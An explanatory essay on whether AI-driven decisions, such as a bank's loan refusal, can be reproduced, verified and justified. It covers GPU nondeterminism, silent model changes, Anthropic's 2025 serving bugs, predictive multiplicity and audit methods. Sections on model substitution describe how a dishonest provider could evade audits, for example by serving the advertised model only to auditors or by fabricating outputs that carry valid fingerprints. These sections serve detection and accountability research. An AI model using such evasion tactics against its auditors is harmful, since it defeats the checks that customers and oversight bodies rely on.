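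The order of additions can change with the batch size, and also when a server splits a long prompt into chunks or reuses stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same words. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, by comparing the complete list of next-token scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were identical in 177 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, 49 of 90 when the chunks changed, and 3 of 14 when vLLM reused stored calculations. Different scores need not lead to different text, but any difference could change which token is chosen when the top scores are nearly tied.

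A bank that rents a model over the internet cannot remove any of these sources of variation. If it runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can fix the hardware and the batch size. It can also install batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though they run more slowly. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions in He's test were identical. Providers could take the same steps for their customers.

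### Changes around the model

Sometimes the model's input changes even though nobody has typed anything different. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared outputs from different GPUs and found that up to 37.6% of prompts diverged in tests that ran over two calendar days. Llama 3.2's standard template puts the date into the system prompt, so the model read different text after midnight. These differences, which could easily have been blamed on the hardware, disappeared when the researchers held the date constant.

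Many business systems add much more to the prompt than a date. A bank's software might look up passages from the lending manual and include them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If someone edits the manual on Tuesday, the same loan application can get a different recommendation on Wednesday. Tools that fetch outside information also change. In May 2026 Anthropic's web search tool began returning richer data from US securities filings, and in October the company limited the web addresses its hosted agents could open. A model that uses these tools may receive different material even if its parameters stay the same.

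The provider can also change the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got a version with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The model itself may also change while its name stays the same, sometimes by design. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", and according to its *Changelog* (2026) it will keep doing so regularly. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, suggests a more stable model, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can change the configuration that serves a model and still regard it as the same model.

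To estimate how often undisclosed changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Rounding makes these probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so they compared averages over 24 readings and flagged only jumps far outside a service's usual range. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 services, none of them among the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. All but three of the suspected changes were to open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability because the parameters are public.

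These are suspicions, because there was no official record to check them against. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Facchini had the same difficulty with the model whose pattern of bias changed after a year.

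The bank can deal with part of this itself by keeping dated copies of its prompts, its manual and whatever its software retrieved, and by asking for a dated version of the model where one exists. It can't prevent changes on the provider's side, and it may not find out about them unless the provider announces them.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Infrastructure faults can change a model's answers even when the model file stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how such faults made Claude's answers worse for some users over several weeks. In 2024, users had complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a reply that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that the model file had never changed and that the company could see nowhere "where drift could happen".

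The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

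A second fault began on 25 August and came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. It was in Google's compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens faster, and the bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

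Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing these failures. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problem, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback. Its regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

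Suppose a bank had used Sonnet 4 on 31 August and got a bad recommendation because its request went to the wrong server. By the time the applicant complained, Anthropic might have fixed the routing, and a re-run would have produced a sensible answer. The bank could then have told her in good faith that it had checked the system and found nothing wrong. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there anyway and acknowledged that it had fallen short of its own standard.

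## Can a past output be reproduced, and can an outsider verify where it came from?

If the applicant complains three months after the refusal, the bank may want to rerun the model and get the same recommendation word for word. This is now possible with an open-weight model, if somebody kept the right records and is willing to pay for slower servers. It is harder for the applicant and her ombudsman, who usually can't run the provider's model, to judge from outside whether the recommendation came from the model the bank named. Statistical tests and cryptography can help, though the strongest methods need the provider's cooperation.

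### Making a server repeat itself

The most direct method is to use batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of additions fixed. This is hardest for attention, the step in which the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. A server normally splits a long attention sum into as many parts as will keep the GPU busy, so the size of each part depends on the load. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of the parts, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

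Horace He timed these kernels on a single GPU running a small model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM.

The slowdown also affects customers who don't need repeatable answers, as Gond, Kamath and colleagues showed in *LLM-42* (2026). With 11 ordinary requests in progress, SGLang, another program for serving language models, produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

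Their own system, LLM-42, writes text the fast way and checks it afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary kernels, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. It processes those tokens again in a batch whose size never changes, which keeps the order of the additions the same.
3. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
4. If the two passes differ, the server keeps everything before the first difference, takes the second pass's choice at that point, and continues from there.

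Only requests marked as deterministic go through the check. In the test where one of 11 requests was marked this way, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. In the prototype, each check briefly pauses every other request, and the server can't reuse stored calculations from earlier turns of a conversation.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, keep the fast kernels and hold the batch size constant instead. If 40 requests are active, their server adds 216 dummy entries to bring the batch to 256. It processes each new prompt on its own and ties the random numbers to the request rather than to its place in the batch. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds on ordinary vLLM, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The padding wastes computation when few requests are active, and with only one, CoRun can be slower than batch-invariant kernels.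 CoRun would suit a bank that re-runs ten thousand old files overnight better than one that answers applicants one at a time. Zhao and colleagues tested determinism on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output, though they also give a mathematical argument that longer outputs will match.

Zhao and colleagues also tested LLM-42 and found it slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues had found it faster in seven of eight workloads. Zhao and colleagues are promoting a rival system, but their result may hold for larger models. The server discarded 18% of its tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with a model that routes each token through only some of its parts, and Gond and colleagues measured speed only on an 8-billion-parameter model without such routing.

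Qin and colleagues require a server to return the same token scores, to the last bit, whenever the model, configuration, prompt and random state are the same, whatever else the server is doing. Their system, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof. vLLM's batch-invariant mode met the requirement in all 784 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B but often failed with Gemma 3 4B. In one Gemma configuration, the scores from generating a text one token at a time matched the scores from processing the finished text in one go in only 5 of 384 comparisons. This could mislead an auditor who checks a text by processing it in one go, which is faster than regenerating it token by token.

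Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof for its engine is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 lines of working code. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in a simulated series of long conversations. It runs on only one GPU, and the proof assumes the compiler is correct. The guarantee also covers only consistency, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that answered every prompt with the same meaningless token would be deterministic.

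For a bank that wants to do this today, vLLM is probably the easiest place to start. Its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as a beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, on several of AMD's Instinct GPUs and, with some restrictions, on Intel's. The developers' list of tested models includes DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and several versions of Llama and Qwen, but not Gemma 3. None of these systems guarantees that replaying a request on a different type of GPU will produce the same output.

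### What a replay needs

Even a perfectly deterministic server can only repeat a request if someone can restore everything that went into it.

| What the replay needs | Who usually has it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the weights (the model's parameters) | Provider | The re-run tests a different model |
| The serving software, its settings and the numerical precision | Provider | Near-ties between tokens may go the other way |
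| The type and number of GPUs | Provider | The same |
| The full context, including every system prompt and the date | Split between provider and bank | The model processes a different text |
| The temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | Split between provider and bank | The software draws different tokens |
| Everything that tools and searches returned | Bank, if its software saved it | The model works from today's manual or web page |

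When a provider retires a model, the bank's records cannot replace the weights. The provider may still have them. Anthropic, for example, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But stored weights are of little use to the applicant unless someone is willing or obliged to run them, using software and hardware that may be years out of date. If the weights are gone, the remaining evidence is the recorded output and any tests that people ran while the model was in service.

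Agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools, are harder to replay. Suppose the bank's agent looks up the applicant's employer in an online company register, finds it listed as dissolved and recommends refusal. A week later the register's operator corrects the mistake. An agent that visits the live site will then find the employer listed as active, and the refusal will look inexplicable. If the bank's software saved the original page, an investigator can give the agent that copy and see whether it recommends refusal again.

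An exact replay works only as long as the re-run follows the original path. If the agent opens a different page at the third step, the replay has to stop, because nobody has a copy of what that page contained in the spring. The investigator also can't repeat a step that changed something in the world, such as cancelling the applicant's overdraft. They have to simulate the bank's system instead, and the simulation may respond differently from the real one.

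### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay is meant to produce the same tokens as the original run. If a 400-word recommendation comes out identical, the recorded model and settings almost certainly could have produced it, and it becomes much harder to argue that somebody altered the text later. A match on the single word "refuse" is weak evidence, because many other models would have produced the same word. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because the record may be false or the replay may have used a different GPU.

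In a statistical replay, the investigator runs the request many times and counts the results. This can't establish what the model originally produced, so the investigator still needs a record of that output. It does show how typical the output was, which an exact replay can hide. If a model refuses an applicant in 77% of runs, replaying one of those refusals with its original seed will produce a refusal every time.

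Statistical replay is also the right way to test whether an error caused a decision. In the earlier example, refusal rates of 77% on the faulty file and 30% on the corrected one gave a 61% probability that the error caused the refusal. If those rates came from 100 runs on each file, the 95% confidence interval would be about 46% to 72%, and a court could reasonably doubt that the error was more likely than not the cause. With 400 runs on each, the interval narrows to between 54% and 67%. The extra runs would cost very little. The investigator would still need the original weights but could probably use a different GPU, since small rounding differences rarely change an average by much.

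### Judging a model by its text

The bank's supplier may rent the model from another company, so the name on the invoice does not prove which model answered. A provider may also covertly use a different model from the one it advertises and bills for, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. It may do this to save money or because the advertised model is overloaded.

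Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave customers a way to check. The customer sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then computes

D = (average match among the service's answers) + (average match among the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

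If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same group match at 20 positions on average, and two answers from different groups match at 14. Then D is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. To check whether this could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate D after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 12 or more, the two sources probably differ.

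With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization (storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. A flag does not prove fraud, because a bug in the sampling software can also change the answers. With a closed model, a customer has no trusted copy and can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. This may reveal a change, but it can't show that the first version was the right one.

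A provider could also use a cheaper model for only a few requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies this case. Honest providers differ in their temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, and a test that tolerates these differences is less sensitive. When the researchers allowed for them, their adapted versions of Gao's test and a later rival never detected a provider that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

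API-TAIL measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for the overall temperature, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in fees, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. But it did badly in a case that a bank might well care about, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. In that case, it never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

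These tests also evaluate a batch of answers as a whole. Even if the ombudsman learns that a service replaced about a tenth of the answers, the applicant won't know whether hers was one of them.

### Checking the text against the weights

An auditor who has the weights can check an answer token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that much serving software samples by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total:

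z(i) + T × g(i)

The score *z* and the temperature *T* are as before, and *g* is a random number that depends on the seed. An auditor who knows the seed can recompute every *g*, run the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, and check whether the copy would have picked the same token at each position. Where the tokens differ, the gap between their totals measures how serious the mismatch is.

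With an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens matched, and most of the rest differed because rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues secretly reduced the precision of the model's parameters from 16 bits to 4, about 300 tokens were enough to tell the difference almost perfectly. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, more than one loan recommendation usually contains. Providers could also run this check on their own servers. It might have caught some of the faults that Anthropic's regular tests missed in 2025.

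The provider has to let customers choose the seed. Otherwise auditors can only test at a temperature of zero, and a dishonest provider could use the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

Other methods require the provider to save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes. In *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), the fingerprint records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Each record takes up only 258 bytes. An auditor processes the same text on a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work done by untrusted computers. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The project could also check answers at random and penalize cheating, since the choice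 of answers to check could not be predicted.

Ong and colleagues report no errors in their experiments with TOPLOC, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed threshold misses small changes such as quantization. A more basic weakness is that a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text. Someone at the provider could write a refusal by hand, run it through the right model and save a valid fingerprint. The check with a shared seed would probably expose this, because the sampler would have picked different words.

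A provider might also serve customers with a cheaper model and run the one it claims to offer only when an auditor queries it. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes to prevent this by making the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity before the auditor's query arrives.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

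A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The bank could put its rule, "refuse above 8%", through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, then publish the string and keep the rule secret. If it later produced a different rule, the new string would not match the published one. The bank would have to add a long random number to the rule before hashing it, because otherwise a competitor could hash "refuse above 1%", "refuse above 2%" and so on until one matched. A provider can commit to a model's weights in the same way.

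A zero-knowledge proof can also convince the applicant that the committed model, applied to her file, gave the result in her letter, while revealing nothing else about the model. Roughly, the provider rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, commits to the numbers that solve them and answers random questions about those numbers. If the numbers failed to satisfy even one equation, the answers would almost certainly reveal it.

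Such a proof would take little computation for the toy credit formula, but it is usually far too slow for language models. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces*, full proofs take 1,000 to 10,000 times as long as running the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and zkLLM, from 2024, which took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model's calculation and 803 seconds to prove it. Ong and colleagues read the zkLLM figures as the times to generate and check a proof. On either reading, a 2,000-token answer would take weeks.

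In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduced the computation needed for a proof by proving only part of the calculation. They divided a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks, committed to the values at every boundary and then proved five chunks: the first, the last and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes on a machine with two terabytes of memory. Checking it took 46 seconds and did not require the model's weights. But if one of the 161 chunks between the first and last was false, the audit had less than a 2% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

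The choice of chunks also has to come from outside the provider. If the provider can work out in advance which chunks will be audited, it can keep changing its false values until the audit misses them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, a small model.

Lim and Yong's system reveals some information about the weights, so its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because the usual floating-point arithmetic is awkward to express as equations. In their tests, the two versions ranked the same next token highest about 85% of the time. If the bank used the floating-point version to refuse the applicant, a valid proof about the whole-number version would not show how that refusal came about.

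### Attested hardware

Attested hardware requires much less computation, but it also requires trust in a chip manufacturer. Some processors have a protected mode in which the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. If the software also hashes the weights, an auditor can check the signature and see which model the machine was running. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports a slowdown of under 7% for most typical requests to language models.

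The weak point is physical access. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires someone to attach a device to the machine's memory. A hacker in another country is unlikely to manage that, but if the suspect is the provider, the machine may be in its own building.

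### Kroll's procedural regularity

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to hold institutions to their own rules. The goal is "procedural regularity", which means that the institution fixed its rule in advance, applied it to everyone and did not design it to harm a particular person. The paper argues that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Published code does not show that the institution used it for a given decision, and if the decision involved chance, nobody can repeat it from the code alone.

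Applied to the bank, their proposal would work roughly like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes commitments to its model and its 8% limit.
2. When it decides a case, it also commits to the applicant's data and the result.
3. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model and limit, applied to the committed data, produce that result.
4. If she sues, a court can order the bank to open the commitments, and the bank can't substitute a more respectable rule.

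If a bank draws lots among borderline applicants and picks the random seed alone, it can try seeds until the applicant it favors wins. To prevent this, the bank has to commit to a secret number first and then combine it with a number it can't control, such as the result of a public dice roll, to set the seed. Anyone can then check the draw without trusting the bank.

Kroll and colleagues use the US Diversity Visa Lottery as an example of a decision that could work this way. In 2011 the State Department canceled the lottery's results because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of entries. If the department had committed to the faulty program in advance, it could have given every entrant a valid proof that the program had run as promised. Somebody would still have had to examine the program, or notice the odd pattern among the winners, to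 discover that the draw was unfair.

The same limit applies to Houston's teachers. A proof could have assured them that SAS had applied the same formula to everyone, without revealing the formula, but not that the formula or the lists of students were right. For the loan applicant, a valid proof would confirm that the committed model computed a 10% risk from the data in her file. But if the bank also has to open its commitment to her data, she can see the stranger's missed payment and use her bank statements to show that it isn't hers.

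## How much does a decision depend on chance in training and in wording?

Even if the bank can replay the applicant's refusal exactly and prove which model produced it, another model that was just as accurate might have given her the loan. The toy credit formula was −4 + 2*d* + 0.8*m*, where *d* is debt as a share of income and *m* is the number of missed payments. Suppose the provider had trained it on a slightly different set of past loans and got

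s = −4.2 + 2.6*d* + 0.3*m*

and that both formulas predict defaults equally well overall. The applicant's debt is half her income and her file shows one missed payment, so the first formula gives her a 10% risk. The second gives her 7%, which is under the bank's 8% limit. Someone with debts of 70% of income and no missed payments has the opposite luck, with 7% under the first formula and 8.5% under the second. The bank can't choose between the formulas by their accuracy, and a replay would only repeat the answer of whichever one it bought.

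### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this problem predictive multiplicity. They start with the most accurate model of a given type and consider every competing model whose error rate is at most slightly higher, for example by one percentage point. They then measure two things:

- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model.
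- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the institution switched to a single competing model.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose 100 borrowers fall into four types of 25 people each. Each of four models misclassifies a different type and classifies the other three correctly, so all four models are 75% accurate. Any two models give different predictions for 50 borrowers, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every borrower belongs to a type that one of the models misclassifies, so the ambiguity is 100%.

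Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each 90% accurate on 1,000 applicants, each makes 100 mistakes. They never disagree if they make the same mistakes, and they disagree about 200 applicants if their mistakes don't overlap, because only one model is wrong about each. If the mistakes are independent, the expected number of disagreements is 180. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus twice the best model's error rate, so a competitor that is one percentage point less accurate could change up to 210 predictions.

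A more accurate model lowers this ceiling, but it may not reduce the actual disagreement. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are also more sensitive to chance in training. The result can depend on which records were in the training data, which inputs the developer chose, or which random numbers training started from.

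Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court. Two came from a journalistic investigation of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In one of these, on rearrest for any crime, the best simple model was wrong about a third of the time. Another model, with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, changed 17% of those predictions, and 44% of people would have got a different prediction from at least one such competing model. This second measure, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, it was 73% for African Americans but 37% for white people.

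An auditor could easily underestimate these figures. When Marx and colleagues used standard software to fit 1,100 models to the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, varying only a couple of settings, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. The figures also depend on the performance measure used to judge models equally good, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reported considerably different results when that measure changed. Ambiguity is also a worst-case figure, because it includes a person even if only one competing model in thousands gives them a different prediction.

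### Self-consistency and abstaining

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often models disagree about a person rather than whether any model does. They made 101 versions of a training dataset by drawing records from it at random, so that each version repeated some records and left others out. They trained a model on each version and had all 101 models classify the same people. A person's self-consistency is the probability that two of these models agree about them:

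1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Here *B* is the number of models, of which *B*₀ predict "no" and *B*₁ predict "yes". If the models are unanimous, the result is 1. A split of 51 to 50 gives just under 0.5, and a split of 83 to 18 gives about 0.7.

With random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter of people, it was close to 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. An ordinary fairness test could have missed this, because the average differences in error rates between racial groups were relatively small.

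Cooper and colleagues proposed that the system abstain in such cases. It takes a vote of the 101 models and gives the majority's answer only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of them to agree. On a census dataset about income, this reduced the error rate from 17% to 8% for the people it classified. Close to 40% of the predictions it withheld would have been wrong.

Somebody else has to decide the cases on which the models abstain. On the COMPAS data, the random forests would have abstained for almost half of the people. A variant that averaged groups of models before the vote abstained less often, but its error rate on the income data was 14%. A bank would presumably send the undecided applications to a credit officer, who might not be consistent either. If all 101 models learn from records with the same mistake, they can also all agree on a wrong decision.

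### Do the differences affect real decisions?

Multiplicity was milder in a prison system than in the COMPAS experiments. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Most disagreements were about people close to the cutoff, even though the models gave quite different weights to the same facts.

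Part of this agreement may come from the study's design. Singh and Castillo only allowed models in which a worse record could never lower the risk score, and they selected for similar error rates across groups. These requirements are sensible, but they limit how much the models can disagree. The 78 models are also only a sample, so a more thorough search might find more people whose classification could change.

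For the disputed cases, they suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with single scoring models trained without the search for fairness, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high-risk from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17% to 31%. A bank could similarly approve anyone accepted by at least one of several equally accurate models. But it would approve more people with every model it added, so the number of models would also be an arbitrary choice.

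The effect of a different score on the outcome also depends on how people use it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models scored 73% of applicants differently. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

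Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is reassuring, but the result is also compatible with an increase of about one point, which would be a substantial advantage because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university didn't use the score as a cutoff. By contrast, at a bank that refuses everyone above 8%, any difference between models that crosses the limit changes the decision.

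### Changing the prompt

These studies concern models trained on a table of past cases. A bank that uses a language model usually chooses an existing one and writes a prompt rather than training its own. Wording the prompt differently may change the recommendation, just as different training data would.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how much wording matters for AI agents. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. Another language model wrote five paraphrases of each task, of the kind that turns "cancel my subscription" into "end my plan". Sensitivity to these paraphrases varied substantially between models, and the latest models showed modest improvements. Most models coped well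 when the researchers reordered data fields, changed date formats or made software tools fail.

The score for robustness to rewording is the model's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original wording, with a maximum of 1. A model can get a perfect score even if individual answers change, as long as as many answers become correct as become wrong. To find the changes, the bank would have to compare each applicant's answers across the different wordings.

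The bank can use the same comparison to test other details that shouldn't matter. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment favoured the stockings on the far right, and a language model can also favour an option because of its place in a list. The bank could run every file twice, once with "approve" listed first and once with "refuse" first. It could also add an irrelevant fact, such as the applicant's favourite sport, and count how many recommendations change. It needs to repeat the original prompt too, since answers can vary even when nothing changes. If 5% of recommendations differ between identical runs and 8% differ when the order is reversed, the order probably explains only about three percentage points of the 8%.

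Borderline cases are probably the hardest to check, because people disagree about them too. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements among Reddit moderators, compared a language model's predictions with individual moderators' decisions. It concluded that subtle misbehaviour and borderline trolling remain a blind spot for language models. In such cases, a bank or a website can show that a recommendation changes with the wording, but not which recommendation was right.

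### Success over repeated runs

A system that succeeds 90% of the time can still be unreliable over repeated runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call the probability that all *k* attempts succeed pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds pass@k. This system's pass@8 is practically 100%, which may be good enough for a programmer who can try eight solutions and keep the one that works. But a bank acts on a single recommendation per applicant, so it needs every one to be sound.

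Independence matters a great deal here. Suppose the system always handles nine types of application correctly and always fails on a tenth, and that all ten are equally common. Its success rate is still 90%, but if the bank runs a randomly chosen application eight times, all eight runs succeed 90% of the time. To distinguish these cases, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, calculate its success rate *p*, and average

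(2*p* − 1)²

over all tasks. The result is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A system with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64. The one that always fails on the same type of application scores 1, because this measure concerns consistency and not correctness. The bank would probably prefer the second system, since it can find the bad type in testing and send those applications to a person.

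Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study's overall reliability score also covers robustness to changes and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved only slightly, much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and hardly any on research tasks. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, and the customer-service sample was small, at 26 tasks. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

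### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually doesn't wrong the person it affects. A credit model follows rules, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of being lawless. They think a complaint about arbitrariness makes most sense as a claim that the lender's method serves its own aims badly, but lenders don't owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. A lender does wrong an applicant if it refuses her because of her race or ignores criteria it promised to apply, though not because the decision was arbitrary.

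By this definition, the refusal at the start of this section may not be arbitrary, because the other formula would have served the bank no better. Black and colleagues think the applicant still has a complaint. She can ask why she should bear the consequences of one model when an equally accurate one would have accepted her, and the bank can't answer by pointing to the model's accuracy. They distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which somebody deliberately left to chance. A lottery for scarce public housing can be justified as a fair way to choose between people with equal claims, but a refusal that depended on which training run the developer happened to keep is harder to defend.

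Creel and Hellman do see a moral problem when many institutions use the same model. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 3% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three banks refuse about 27 of every million sound applicants. If they share a model, all three refuse the same 30,000. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong is excluding people from so many opportunities, and that arbitrariness matters because it leaves the exclusion unjustified. Competition between model providers may not solve this, since models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

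Their argument is most persuasive for private lenders and employers, their main examples. A prison service arguably owes more to the people it assesses, because they can't go to a competitor. Even for a bank, accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't depend on whether the bank wronged the applicant. A forum can ask the bank to justify its choice of model even if no applicant had a right to a different model.

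Black and colleagues also see multiplicity as an opportunity. If several models are equally accurate, a lender can pick the one with the smallest disparities between groups, or the one that relies least on facts applicants can't change. They argued in 2022 that American lending law pressed lenders to do this, because its official commentary treated some practices with unequal effects as discriminatory if a less unequal practice would meet the same business need. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Kim and colleagues went further and proposed a legal duty to make a reasonable search for such models before using any model.

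How much this would help is uncertain. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a case of healthcare allocation and found that the promised benefits did not materialise, partly because all the equally good models rated certain qualified people as risky. If the loan applicant were one of those people, every bank might refuse her, even if each had trained its own model.

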